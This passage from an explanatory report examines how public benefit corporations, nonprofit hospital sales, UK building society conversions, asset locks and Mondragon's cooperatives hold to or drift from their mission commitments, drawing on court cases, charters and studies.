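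But the directors may also take the highest bid, and the stockholders can replace directors who refuse it. Dammann points out that a company that gives up large profits for its mission is an obvious takeover target. Suppose a PBC could earn $100 million a year but spends $30 million on its public benefit, and investors value companies at ten times their earnings. The shares are then worth $700 million. A buyer could offer $850 million, vote to drop the PBC form, stop the spending and own a company worth $1 billion. The old stockholders and the buyer would each gain $150 million, and the people who had received the $30 million a year would have no vote on the change.

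A charter that requires a two-thirds vote to give up public benefit status would stop a buyer who acquires 51 percent of the shares, but not one who acquires all of them. To prevent the second case, more than a third of the votes must belong to someone who will not sell.

### Who invests, and what listed companies write

Dorff and colleagues obtained a list of PBCs from the Delaware Secretary of State and looked for every one that had raised money between 2013 and 2019. They found 295, which had raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds. Most of the largest backers were conventional venture capital firms, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. More than half of the money went to ten companies, including about $480 million to the insurer Lemonade.

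PBCs raised less per round than other companies with the same backers. The median round was $2 million for PBCs and $2.9 million for the others. The gap was wider in later-stage venture rounds, at $5 million against $21 million. PBCs still had smaller rounds after Dorff and colleagues controlled for the company's age, its industry, the year and the stage of funding. They suggest that investors may be limiting their risk with an unfamiliar form, but they do not rule out other explanations.

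Profit-seeking investors are clearly willing to fund PBCs, but their reasons are less clear. They may expect a public mission to attract customers, and companies that sell to consumers did receive about half the money despite being only a third of the total. They may also have concluded that the duty to balance will not cost them much. The data record who invested and how much, but not the terms of the deals, so they cannot show whether investors negotiated a veto over spending on the mission or a promise to give up PBC status later.

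Charters are public once a company lists its shares. Dammann read the charters of all nineteen PBCs that had listed by the end of 2023, leaving out one shell company. The first to list was Laureate Education, which runs private universities, in 2017. For seventeen of the PBCs, he also collected the charters of twenty ordinary companies of similar size and time on the market.

| Provision or signal | Listed PBCs, out of 19 |
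|---|---|
| More than a majority needed to drop PBC status | 4 |
| Share classes with unequal votes | 9 |
| At least one of those two | 11 |
| Certificate from B Lab, for the company or its operating subsidiaries | 12 |
| At least one of the three | 16 |
| Any provision making it easier for stockholders to sue over the mission | 0 |

Dammann considers the sixteen reassuring and thinks legislators should let companies keep experimenting. He also finds that PBCs whose law firms had handled more such listings were more likely to have protective clauses, which suggests that inexperience explains some of the weak charters. Yet thirteen of the fifteen charters that let a simple majority end PBC status required a larger majority to change some other provision, so their lawyers knew how to protect PBC status but didn't.

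Five of the sixteen companies had only the B Lab certificate, which Dammann himself does not consider a commitment. Unequal voting shares do bind outside investors, but they usually put the founders in control, so the mission is safe only while the founders support it. Anthropic instead has a special class of shares that belongs to a trust.

### Reports that few people see

The evidence on reporting is old and comes mostly from outside Delaware. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for benefit reports from companies formed under four other states' benefit corporation laws. Only 8 percent of his sample had produced one. None of the four states required companies to file the report with the state or set an express penalty for failing to write it.

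Many of those companies were probably small and new, and compliance may have improved since. An outsider cannot easily repeat Murray's count in Delaware, because a PBC has to send its report only to its stockholders. If a company has not made a report public, an outsider cannot tell whether it wrote a good one or none at all.

### Etsy and xAI

People often confuse a PBC with a "B Corp", a company certified by the nonprofit B Lab. B Lab scores companies on their treatment of workers, communities and the environment, certifies those that score high enough, and requires them to requalify periodically. A PBC keeps its legal status until its stockholders vote to end it, and no one scores its conduct. Certification is therefore better evidence of what a company has done, but the legal form at least gives directors a continuing duty. B Lab tries to combine the two by requiring certified companies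 to eventually adopt the legal form or make comparable changes to their charters.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, let its B Lab certification lapse rather than become a PBC. B Lab had certified it in 2012, and it listed its shares in 2015 as an ordinary Delaware corporation. In 2017 activist investors pressed for better returns, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut jobs. To stay certified, Etsy would have had to convert to a PBC, which at the time required approval from two thirds of the voting stock, and its management decided not to try.

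That required no stockholder vote, and no one could have sued to prevent it. Etsy never had a PBC's legal duties, so its case is evidence about private certificates. It also shows how hard it was for a listed company to become a PBC before 2020, when conversion needed the approval of two thirds of all outstanding voting shares and an unvoted share had the same effect as a vote against.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did have the legal form, though in Nevada. When he founded it in 2023, its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an outside assessment every year and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. That is considerably more than Delaware asks.

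In May 2024, within about a year of its founding, xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI at the time, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relies on state records reported by CNBC. The press did not report the change until the following year. Nevada's stricter reporting rules applied to xAI only while it chose to remain a benefit corporation.

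### Permission and compulsion

Michael Dorff, who wrote the investment study with two others, later wrote a book recommending the public benefit corporation to entrepreneurs. McDonnell reviewed the book and agrees with much of it, including Dorff's view that the statutes help companies that already want to behave well but are poor tools for forcing others to. A board that wants to hold back a profitable product because it might hurt outsiders can say so openly. A stockholder who sues over the lost profit must then show that no sensible person would have made the same choice.

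That protection is real but narrow. Some scholars argue that ordinary companies already have enough freedom, since a board only has to claim that its good works will eventually benefit stockholders. The PBC form matters most to directors who will not make that claim, as craigslist's would not, or who are about to sell the company.

The form compels a little, although critics complain that it compels nothing. Directors who never considered the named benefit would breach their duty, and so would a board that sent stockholders no report. But directors who consider the benefit and then choose profit almost every time are probably safe.

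McDonnell argues that the lack of enforcement defeats the main purpose of the public benefit corporation. A founder who intends to give up some profit wants to prove it to like-minded investors, employees and customers, and a promise that no one can enforce proves little. Founders who care only about profit can easily make the same promise, and the label could lose its value for everyone once they disappoint people. Dorff acknowledges this danger but would wait until the form is common before toughening the law. McDonnell would toughen it now, even if that drives away investors who want the reputation without giving up any profit.

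Dorff suggests that companies commit to measurable trade-offs without waiting for legislators to act. A company could commit to a minimum level of earnings alongside minimum standards for employees' pay and time off, or to a fixed share of low-income apartments in each building. McDonnell likes the idea but worries that managers would concentrate on whatever the company measures and neglect the rest. For example, a landlord could meet its quota of low-income apartments but let them fall into disrepair.

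McDonnell would rather give employees, and perhaps customers and local communities, a part in running the company, so that they negotiate the trade-offs themselves. In Grossman and Hart's terms, they would receive some of the residual control rights. He concedes that decisions would become slower and more contentious, because these groups want different things.

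## Hospitals: promises made when a charity is sold

Nonprofit organizations own more than half of America's community hospitals. Like other charities, they answer to state attorneys general, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can withdraw their tax exemption. When a charity sells a hospital to a company, this oversight no longer applies to the hospital, and officials try to replace it with covenants in the sale contract.

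### A tax standard that moved without a sale

A hospital can also drift from its charitable purpose without a sale or any change to its charter. Federal law exempts organizations with "charitable" purposes from income tax, and the IRS decides what that word requires of a hospital. In Revenue Ruling 56-185 (1956), the IRS required an exempt hospital to operate "to the extent of its financial ability for those not able to pay". Congress had not changed the word "charitable" when the IRS dropped that requirement in Revenue Ruling 69-545 (1969) and asked instead whether the hospital benefited the community. The model hospital in the new ruling ran an emergency room open to everyone, but otherwise admitted only patients who could pay, themselves or through insurance. Medicare and Medicaid had recently begun to cover many elderly and poor patients, and some people expected the need for free care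 to shrink.

Poor patients and groups representing them sued over the change. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), the Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that the new ruling had caused hospitals to turn them away, or that winning the case would get them treated.

Congress tightened the rules in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. A tax-exempt hospital must now assess its community's health needs every three years, publish a financial assistance policy, limit what it charges patients who qualify for help, and check whether patients qualify before aggressively pursuing their debts. But each hospital decides who qualifies, and the law sets no minimum amount of free care.

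KFF, a health policy research organization, estimated that the exemption was worth about $28 billion in 2020, while nonprofit hospitals spent about $16 billion on charity care. Plummer, Socal and Bai (2024) put the value of the exemption at $37.4 billion for 2021. Hospitals reply that they also provide training and research and report losses on Medicaid patients, and on that broader count the benefits exceed the exemption. The 1969 standard allows hospitals to count these benefits, so the two sides partly disagree about what the promise is.

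A hospital's legal form alone does not predict well how much free care it provides. Bai and colleagues (2021) found that in 2018 nonprofit hospitals spent $2.30 of every $100 in expenses on charity care, compared with $3.80 at for-profit hospitals and $4.10 at government ones. Location may explain some of the gap, since many for-profit hospitals operate in southern states with large uninsured populations.

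### Health Midwest: a promise in dollars

In 2003 HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, bought the hospitals of Health Midwest, a nonprofit system in Kansas City, for about $1.1 billion. The money from the sale endowed a charitable foundation. HCA also promised to make $450 million in "capital expenditures" and to provide at least as much charity care as the hospitals had before.

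The Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City sued in 2009, claiming that HCA had spent too little. According to Insurance Journal's *Missouri Judge Says Hospital Corp. Owes Foundation $162M* (2013), Judge John Torrence held a three-week trial in 2011 and in January 2013 ordered HCA to pay $162 million. In December 2015, after further accounting, he raised the award to nearly $434 million.

HCA argued that the cost of two new hospitals it had built, in Independence and Lee's Summit, counted toward the $450 million. The foundation wanted the money spent on the hospitals that HCA had bought. In January 2017 the Missouri Court of Appeals sided partly with HCA and cut the award to $188 million, as KCUR's *Appeals Court Cuts Award To Health Care Foundation From $434M To $188M* (2017) reported. Capital spending can be measured, but the two sides had to litigate which buildings it could go to.

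HCA also argued that the foundation had no standing to sue, according to KCUR (2016). That argument evidently failed, since the foundation kept a $188 million award. The decision came fourteen years after the sale, but money could still compensate for spending HCA should have made a decade earlier.

HCA's charity care promise was based on how much the hospitals had provided in the past. Relias Media's *HCA must pay $162 million for charity care problems* puts that level at $65 million a year and reports that the judge found HCA had broken this promise too. KFF Health News reported that before the sale closed, Irene Cumming, the head of a nearby medical center that treated many poor patients, had warned that the promise did not account for medical inflation. If costs rise by 5 percent a year, for example, $65 million buys only as much care after ten years as $40 million did at the start. HCA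 could then have kept its promise by spending $65 million a year while treating almost two fifths fewer people.

### Caritas Christi: conditions that ran out

Caritas Christi was a Catholic system of six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts. In 2010 it agreed to sell them to Steward Health Care, a new company owned by the New York private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management. Martha Coakley, the state's attorney general, investigated for five months and negotiated extra conditions. Healthcare Finance News' *Massachusetts AG OKs Caritas Christi deal with provisions* reports that Steward promised it would "not close or transfer ownership of any of the hospitals for three years". For two more years the ban on closures depended on financial results, and Steward could close a hospital only after public comment and reporting. Similar terms protected beds for psychiatric patients and for people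 withdrawing from drugs or alcohol. Steward also had to fund $1.5 million of state monitoring over five years.

The attorney general's press release, *AG Coakley Restructures Deal with Steward as Part of Office's Review* (2010), advertised "Unprecedented Oversight Over For-Profit Chain". Critics had asked for a five-to-seven-year ban on selling the hospitals and a foundation to pay for community health programs, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2010), but got neither.

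The last conditions expired in 2015. In 2016 Steward sold its hospitals' land and buildings to a property company, Medical Properties Trust, for about $1.25 billion and began paying rent on them. The money helped Steward buy hospitals in other states and gave Cerberus a return on its investment. Cerberus had given up its ownership by the time Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. That August Steward closed Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the original six, and Nashoba Valley Medical Center, which it had bought later. It gave about five weeks' notice, although state rules called for 120 days. Other operators took over its Massachusetts hospitals that were still open.

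The 2010 ban on closures had expired years before Steward closed Carney, so the closure did not breach it. A longer ban might not have saved the hospital, because a bankrupt company may be unable to keep a hospital open even if it has promised to. A limit on selling the land or on paying owners from the proceeds would have applied while there was still money to protect. In January 2025, Massachusetts passed a law that bars new hospitals from leasing their main campus from a real estate investment trust, the kind of company that had bought Steward's property.

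### Mission Health: "shall not discontinue"

In 2019 HCA bought Mission Health, a nonprofit system based in Asheville, North Carolina, for $1.5 billion. The proceeds went to a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust. HCA agreed that for ten years it "shall not discontinue the provision of" the services listed in a schedule to the contract. These include cancer care, as well as emergency and trauma care "generally consistent with the current Level II Trauma Program". Level II is a level of certification for treating serious injuries.

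The negotiators knew that the list had gaps. The North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) quotes August 2018 emails to HCA from Ronald Paulus, Mission's chief executive. Paulus had wanted the list to illustrate a general promise to keep the hospital much as it was, but HCA did not want vague duties and insisted on a literal list. Paulus accepted this, though he thought it "impossible to ever define such a list", and trusted HCA to use common sense and continue obvious services such as ordinary X-rays.

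While the attorney general's office was reviewing the sale, a lawyer there also noticed the problem and wrote to colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels, but that the contract contained no such promise. The office demanded several changes to the contract before it accepted the sale, but none to this clause.

In December 2023 Josh Stein, then attorney general, sued HCA over emergency and cancer care. The attorney general's office argues that HCA must maintain the listed services at least at the level it found them, and that a service can be so poor that HCA has effectively discontinued it. HCA's lawyers answered that the contract is "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required", as Jones reported in *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*. In their view, HCA would breach the clause only by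 ending a service completely.

The difference matters most for cancer patients. Doctors employed by Mission saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and only 10 in December 2023, after an oncology group and the hospital's last employed oncologist had left. That looks like a breach on the state's reading, though ten patients may be enough on HCA's. The two sides also disagree about whether "oncology services" include complex treatment for blood cancers, because an early draft listed "hematology/oncology" and the final one omitted "hematology."

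On July 27, 2026, Judge Julianna Earp found both readings of "shall not discontinue" reasonable and left the choice between them for trial. But she decided the meaning of "provision" in the state's favor. HCA had argued that a hospital provides a service by offering space, staff and equipment to any doctor who chooses to use them. Earp consulted a dictionary and held that HCA must actually make the services available to patients, writing that HCA "should have said so" if it wanted a different result.

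Earp had a more specific standard for the trauma clause, because the American College of Surgeons publishes criteria for each level of trauma center. One criterion limits intensive care units to two patients per nurse. Two employees, one of them a nurse, testified that Mission's units often had three. Its chief nursing officer said this happened fewer than four times a month, and HCA pointed out that a hospital can miss a few criteria of this type and keep its certification. Earp thought that someone weighing the evidence could still find that exceeding the ratio about 48 times a year was not "generally consistent" with the program, so this claim goes to trial too.

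The word "current" also caused a problem. It appears to fix the standard at the 2014 edition of the surgeons' manual, which was in force at the time of the sale, although both sides had cited the 2022 edition. The editions barely differ on the disputed points, but a drafter should decide whether an outside standard will stay fixed or change with new editions.

The state lost one claim outright. The criteria require an ear, nose and throat surgeon to be promptly available, and the attorney general alleged that Mission had not always had one. Earp found no admissible evidence of this in the record, only a newspaper article that was hearsay and covered 2022 rather than the year in question. Although the standard was clear, the state had neither the surgeons' duty rosters nor a witness to show that Mission had breached it.

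### Who watches HCA, and what they can win

Dogwood has the first right to enforce the promise. If it doesn't act within 40 days of a notice from the attorney general, the attorney general can sue on its behalf. In *HCA potentially not in compliance with purchase deal for NC hospital group* (Carolina Public Press), Dogwood's general counsel, Rachel Ryan, said the contract allows no damages, only "specific performance", a court order requiring HCA to do what it promised.

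An independent monitor also checks HCA's compliance every year. Shortly before the state sued, HCA's lawyers wrote that the monitor had confirmed its compliance every year since 2019, according to Healthcare Dive. But for 2024, Dogwood cited three instances of potential noncompliance, including reduced emergency and cancer care, though HCA had since corrected two of them. WFDD's *Judge allows NC attorney general's lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026) reported that the monitor found two such instances for 2025. One was reduced access to services, including the end of an industrial rehabilitation program, and the other was a federal finding of "immediate jeopardy", the most serious a hospital can receive.

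Earp retired a few days after her ruling, and another judge took over the case. It still had no trial date, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. In October 2026, HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement, according to Asheville Watchdog's *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority* (2026). The two sides had already disagreed about whether the attorney general gave Dogwood proper notice before suing, a question Earp did not have to decide.

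Delay favors HCA because the full promise lasts only until early 2029. After that, HCA may stop a service if it lacks the qualified staff to provide it. If a court ordered HCA in early 2028 to restore cancer care, patients would have one year of full protection left, and nobody could recover money for the years before.

### Blue Cross of California: charging for the exit

Regulators can also let a charity become a business but require that its wealth stay in charitable use. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary's shares to the public. Blue Cross argued that it owed nothing to a new charity because it was still a nonprofit and had only changed how it held its assets.

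Consumer groups and state legislators objected, and the California Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, eventually insisted that the public receive the full value of the business. When Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, it committed more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint stock to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The first plan would have given charity a small fraction of that amount.

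The regulator had two advantages over the officials in North Carolina. It could withhold approval that the company needed, and WellPoint's public share price indicated roughly what the business was worth. Officials who later reviewed OpenAI's restructuring had to judge the value of its nonprofit's stake without a public share price. The California settlement preserved the money for health through the foundations, which could spend their income on other people's care, but it did not require WellPoint to treat its customers as a nonprofit would. Policyholders had to rely on ordinary insurance law and competition.

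### What happens to patients after a conversion

The three sales cannot show what usually happens when a hospital changes hands, because sales that lead to lawsuits or bankruptcy attract more attention than uneventful ones. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how death rates among Medicare patients changed, or in how often hospitals gave recommended care. The converted hospitals also did not start treating a smaller share of poor or minority patients.

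This is good evidence against the view that conversion usually harms patients. It is weaker evidence about people who never reached the hospital or who needed a service the hospital had stopped offering. We can also learn little about long emergency department waits from death rates and recommended care for common conditions.

An earlier study of Medicare patients, by Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), did find that death rates rose in the first year or two after a hospital became for-profit, while staffing fell and profits rose sharply. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. Picone and colleagues had expected new owners to cut the kinds of quality that patients cannot easily see, much as Hart and colleagues predicted that contractors would cut quality that courts cannot verify. The data come from the 1980s and 1990s, so better public reporting since then may explain some of the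 difference from the later result, although neither study tests that.

Duggan and colleagues (2023) studied 258 privatizations of government hospitals between 2000 and 2018. The hospitals became more profitable but admitted fewer patients, and the decline was especially large among those on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Nearby hospitals did not make up for all of the lost Medicaid admissions. Because the sellers were governments and some of the buyers were nonprofits, the study is better evidence about losing public control than about selling a charity.

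The type of buyer may matter too. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 others. Falls, infections and other hospital-acquired complications rose by about 25 percent at the private equity hospitals relative to the comparison group. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, perhaps because the private equity hospitals treated younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere.

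None of these studies separates sales with strong covenants from sales with weak ones. Where Joynt and colleagues found no harm, the covenants may have worked, or the buyers may never have wanted to cut care.

### Which covenants a court could apply

The easiest clause to apply in the Mission contract favored HCA. When HCA closed Asheville Specialty Hospital, which cared for patients who needed long stays, residents asked whether it had broken its promises, and it had not. Asheville Watchdog's *Mission Tries to Retain Beds It Gave up* quotes a clause that gave the buyer "the right to discontinue any LTAC (Long-term Acute Care) Service" at that site after two years. The clause was clear without a trial because it specified the service, the place and the date.

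A judge could apply the Kansas City spending promise for much the same reason. HCA's accounts recorded what it had spent, and the dispute over new hospitals was about a category of spending that a court could define once for the whole period. A ban on closures is even easier to apply, because anyone can see whether a hospital is open. But neither promise ensures good care, since a hospital can stay open with too few nurses, and a large capital budget can be spent on things like a new lobby.

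Quality is harder to protect, though the trauma clause came close. It cited criteria that an outside body had written and that could be checked against hospital records, but the words "generally consistent" weakened them. A numerical limit would have worked better, such as allowing an intensive care unit to exceed two patients per nurse on no more than three shifts a month. Even then, HCA could have met the limit by moving nurses out of the emergency department, where staff described one area with up to 30 patients per nurse. A court can enforce staffing ratios in every department more easily than good care, but somebody must choose the ratios before the sale and revise them as medicine changes.

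The remedy also affects whether anyone will sue in time. The Kansas City foundation stood to win hundreds of millions of dollars for its own charitable work, and it pursued HCA for eight years. Dogwood would pay for a lawsuit out of money meant for its grants and could win only a court order. A fixed payment for every month HCA failed to provide a listed service would give Dogwood a stronger reason to sue, and HCA would still owe the money if the case ended after 2029.

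## Mutuals and cooperatives: when the members can vote to cash out

Patients had no vote when Mission Health sold its hospitals to HCA. A mutual, by contrast, belongs to its customers, such as an insurer's policyholders, and a cooperative belongs to the people who use it or work in it. Each member usually has one vote, however much money they have in the business.

Members who leave can normally take out the money they put in, but not a share of the profits the organization has kept. These reserves pass from one generation of members to the next, unless the current members vote to sell the business and divide the reserves among themselves. A mutual's promise to future members is a benefit commitment because they own nothing yet and cannot vote, unlike its present members, who are its owners.

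### How building societies became banks

Building societies are British mutuals that lend savers' money to people buying homes. The earliest ones closed once they had housed all their members. Permanent societies, which began in 1845, also accepted savers who did not want a house. By the mid-1990s, the societies had reportedly built up £16 billion in reserves.

*Mutuality and Corporate Governance* (Cook, Deakin and Hughes, 2001) argues that the old law put these reserves almost completely out of the members' reach. A healthy society, for example, could dissolve only if three quarters of its members, holding at least two thirds of the shares, signed a document. In practice, only failed societies dissolved.

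The Building Societies Act 1986 let a society transfer its business to a company. If the company was new, the transfer needed the votes of a majority of the borrowers and three quarters of the savers who voted, and at least 20 percent of eligible savers had to vote. To deter people from joining just for a payout, the act limited any priority right to shares in the company to those who had been members for at least two years. One expert predicted in 1987 that no more than a handful of societies would convert.

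Abbey National, then the second-largest society, wanted to give free shares to all its members, including recent ones. In a test case in January 1989, the judge called the point "very obscure" and read the two-year rule narrowly. Under that reading, a society could favor its newer members over the general public, as long as it did not favor them over anyone else with rights to shares under the transfer document. As Cook and colleagues point out, this meant people could join a society shortly before it converted and still collect a windfall.

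Five large societies left the sector in 1997. The windfall figures below come mostly from *The Independent*'s "Who shares in the great pay-out?" (1999), and the later history comes from a list kept by the Building Societies Association (BSA).

| Society | Converted | Typical windfall per member | What had become of it by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | £130 | Santander, a Spanish bank, had bought it in 2004 |
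| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | £1,355 | Santander had just bought it |
| Halifax | 1997 | £2,555 | Part of HBOS, which Lloyds had agreed to take over |
| Woolwich | 1997 | £1,500 | Barclays had bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | 1997 | £1,000 | Bank of Ireland had owned it since it converted |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | £2,315 | The government had nationalized it |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | £610 | The government had nationalized its mortgages, and Santander had its savings accounts |

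Ipsos' *MFS Windfall Survey* (1997) valued the free shares from four of that year's flotations (three building societies and an insurer) at just under £31 billion.

### Carpetbaggers and managers

The press called people who opened accounts to collect a windfall "carpetbaggers." The Independent reported that Nationwide received 25,000 applications a day in June 1997, though it had not announced any plan to convert, and stopped opening accounts. The newspaper estimated that a determined carpetbagger with accounts in several places could have made £31,000 in a little over six months.

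The legal thresholds gave societies less protection than they seemed to. By 1998 the government had raised the required turnout among savers to 50 percent, but in a debate that July the MP Andrew Love warned that a society would find it hard to resist the "moral pressure" of a simple majority (Hansard, 1998). He was proved right the next year at Bradford & Bingley, where members voted 62 percent in favor of converting, against the board's advice. The result did not meet the legal requirements, and 60 percent of the borrowers who voted wanted to remain a mutual, but the board began the conversion anyway. Members had expected about £2,000 each and got less than a third of that.

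Managers had led most of the earlier conversions, and they often gained from them. When Lloyds took over the Cheltenham & Gloucester society in 1995, the society's chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his salary. Conversion also protected a society's board from a hostile takeover for five years.

### The case for converting

Several converting societies said they needed better access to capital. A bank can sell new shares to investors, while a building society has to rely on its profits and certain kinds of borrowing. A parliamentary group concluded in 2004 that the drive for new capital was the main cause of the conversions, according to Bright Law's *Demutualisation of building societies and financial mutuals in UK*.

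Cook and colleagues found little support for this explanation in the societies' behaviour. Those that converted had more capital than the rest, and all of them tried to reduce their capital ratios afterwards. American life insurers with large surpluses were also more likely to convert, which suggests that reserves attract people who want to divide them. The Building Societies Association partly funded Cook and colleagues' research, which is a reason for some caution. But Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, also rejects the view that mutuals had become redundant, and concludes that changes in the industry made conversion necessary only in a few cases where a larger company took over a small society.

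The other main argument was consent. In 1988 a Treasury minister told Parliament that it was for the members to decide whether to convert, and that the law set "stringent voting thresholds" (Hansard, 1988). In 1997 the next government was reluctant to restrict conversions because doing so could "frustrate the will of the members" (Hansard, 1997). That will was often clear, and *A suitable case for conversion?* (Hardern, 1997) cites majorities of 97 percent.

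Members' consent is a better argument for cashing out a mutual than shareholders' consent is for a company with a public mission, because the members include many of the people the organization promised to serve. But the building society members who voted to cash out were also dividing wealth that others had a claim to. Co-op News' *The big bang; how demutualisation of building societies failed* objects that the money came partly from members who had died, and that the votes left out people who might join later.

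Present members each had one vote, but they did not all have the same interests either. Michael Hardern, a freelance butler who led the campaign to convert Nationwide, told its members that they would wait "over 200 years" to get the same value from mutuality. A parliamentary committee put the figure for a typical borrower at four years. Both figures could be right for different members. Suppose that conversion costs customers half a percentage point a year, about the gap that the accounting firm KPMG found in 1999 between the interest margins of building societies and large commercial lenders. A borrower with a £60,000 mortgage would lose £300 a year, which would use up a £1,500 windfall in five years. A carpetbagger with £100 in savings would lose 50 pence a year and take 3,000 years to use up the same windfall.

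None of the ten building societies that converted or merged into banks between 1989 and 2000 is still independent, according to BSA's *Mergers and conversions*. Northern Rock, one of the ten, told a parliamentary inquiry that mutual status "does not encourage efficiency," according to the mortgage trade magazine MPA. The government nationalized it less than two years after the inquiry reported in 2006. This record doesn't prove that conversion caused the failures, because banks that had never been mutuals also collapsed in 2008. Loss of independence is also weak evidence against conversion, since mergers with other societies eliminated 115 of 200 building societies between 1981 and 1993. The prices customers paid are more informative. Two surveys in 1998 found that nine of the ten cheapest of Britain's thirty largest mortgage lenders were building societies.

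### Nationwide's charity clause

Nationwide's members rejected Hardern and his allies by almost three to one in a board election in July 1997. That November, the society began requiring new members to give up any future windfall. Under Nationwide's *Charitable assignment*, they agree that if the society ever transfers its business to a company, their payout will go to the Nationwide Foundation, a charity, or to other charities it chooses. Existing members kept their rights.

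A member cannot revoke the agreement, and nobody can amend it without the consent of both Nationwide and the foundation. Both also promise never to release anyone from it, and the foundation can enforce it in court. Nationwide may stop asking new members to sign, but those who have already signed stay bound.

Requiring windfalls to go to charity works differently from raising the vote threshold. A carpetbagger might deposit £100 in the hope of a £2,000 windfall. If a higher threshold cuts the chance of conversion from one in two to one in twenty, her expected gain falls from £1,000 to £100, but she still joins, because her deposit earns interest and she can withdraw it later. She and everyone else who makes the same calculation then add their votes for conversion. If her windfall must go to charity, she expects to gain nothing from conversion, however likely it is, and has no reason to join.

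The charity clause also becomes stronger as members who joined before November 1997 close their accounts or die. It was still new when Nationwide's members voted on conversion again in July 1998. Most had joined before it took effect and stood to gain about £2,000 each. The members rejected conversion by only 50.8 to 49.2 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Nationwide members back board and remain a mutual*, so fairly few extra carpetbaggers could have reversed the result.

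Some versions are weaker. Under Newbury Building Society's *Charitable Assignment*, new members give up their windfall only for the first five years, which deters speculators but lets longer-standing members cash out. Even Nationwide's version applies only to members' windfalls, so it does not stop managers from seeking the higher pay of a listed bank or persuading members that the society needs capital.

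### LV=: a sale that fell short of the threshold

Most voting members of LV=, an insurer formerly named Liverpool Victoria, supported its sale, but the sale failed because it required the support of 75 percent of those who voted. The board had agreed in December 2020 to sell the business to Bain Capital, an American private equity firm, for £530 million. According to The Independent, the board argued that it would be unfair to ask members to pay for the investment the insurer needed. Global Reinsurance (2021) reports that 119,225 members, or 69 percent of valid votes, supported the sale on December 10, 2021, and 52,561 opposed it. The sale would have passed if about 9,600 of the opponents had supported it.

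Only 15 percent of the 1.16 million members voted. LV='s constitution required a 50 percent turnout for any sale to a company that was not a mutual, so even a unanimous vote would have failed under that rule. But the board had also asked members to remove the requirement. According to *Update regarding the future of Liverpool Victoria* (2021), a letter from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, removing it required the support of 75 percent of those who voted and a court's approval, but no minimum turnout. At a turnout of 15 percent, about 11 percent of the members could have carried the vote to remove it. A drafter who sets a high threshold for a sale has to set one at least as high for changing that threshold.

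The result also does not show how well a 75 percent rule would hold against a large payout. LV= offered members £100 each, or £111 million in total, a small fraction of what Halifax's members had received. After the vote, Royal London, another mutual insurer, proposed a merger that would let LV='s members become Royal London members, according to S&P Global (2021).

### Asset locks

Unlike Nationwide's clause, which redirects a payout, an asset lock forbids paying out an organization's accumulated wealth to its members or owners. Cooperative law in Italy, France and some other countries provides for indivisible reserves, which members cannot divide among themselves even when the cooperative closes. Any reserves left after closure generally go to other cooperatives or to a similar cause.

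In Britain the strength of an asset lock depends on the society's legal form. A co-operative society can write a lock into its rules and require a larger vote to change it, but it cannot legally make the lock permanent, according to Local Trust's *Information on asset locks* (2021). Co-operatives UK's *Asset lock provisions* explains that only a community benefit society, which exists to serve the wider community, can adopt a statutory lock. Once it has done so, its members cannot remove the lock by any majority, and the society may transfer its assets only to certain bodies, such as charities and organizations with an equivalent lock.

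Under the FCA's *RFCCBS 9.8 Powers against community benefit societies with statutory asset locks*, the regulator can also order a society that breaches its statutory lock to bring the assets back. Future beneficiaries do not have to rely on the present members to enforce the lock against themselves.

Even a statutory lock lasts only as long as the statute. The old building society laws also locked up the societies' reserves, until Parliament changed the laws in 1986. And a lock doesn't restrict how an organization behaves while it keeps its money.

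### Mondragon: members and employees

Mondragon, a group of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, drifted from worker ownership without any member cashing out. Its first cooperative, Fagor, began in 1956, made household appliances, and became the group's largest industrial cooperative. At its peak, Fagor had more than eighteen plants in six countries and about 11,000 workers, according to *Industria-kooperatiba eredua ezbaian*. Most of the workers it added abroad were ordinary employees, with no vote and no share in the profits.

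When Fagor went bankrupt in 2013, it had about 1,900 members, 200 Basque workers on short-term contracts and 3,500 employees abroad, so about a third of its workers were members. Mondragon's insurance company was to pay the members 80 percent of their salaries for two years, and the group said it would try to find them jobs in its other cooperatives. GEO, a publication about cooperatives, reported that it was unclear what would happen to the foreign employees.

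Fagor was not unusual within the group. In 2013 Mondragon's cooperatives controlled 122 foreign subsidiaries with about 11,000 workers. Global Dialogue reports that a study of Mondragon's factories in China found low pay, long hours and harsh conditions, much like those in factories owned by ordinary foreign companies. Members had voted to expand abroad.

Differences between national laws make it difficult to turn a foreign subsidiary into a cooperative. But Errasti, Bretos and Marcuello (2018) drew on 75 interviews at two of Mondragon's multinational cooperatives and found that managers used such obstacles to justify leaving the subsidiaries as they were, when the underlying reasons had more to do with power.

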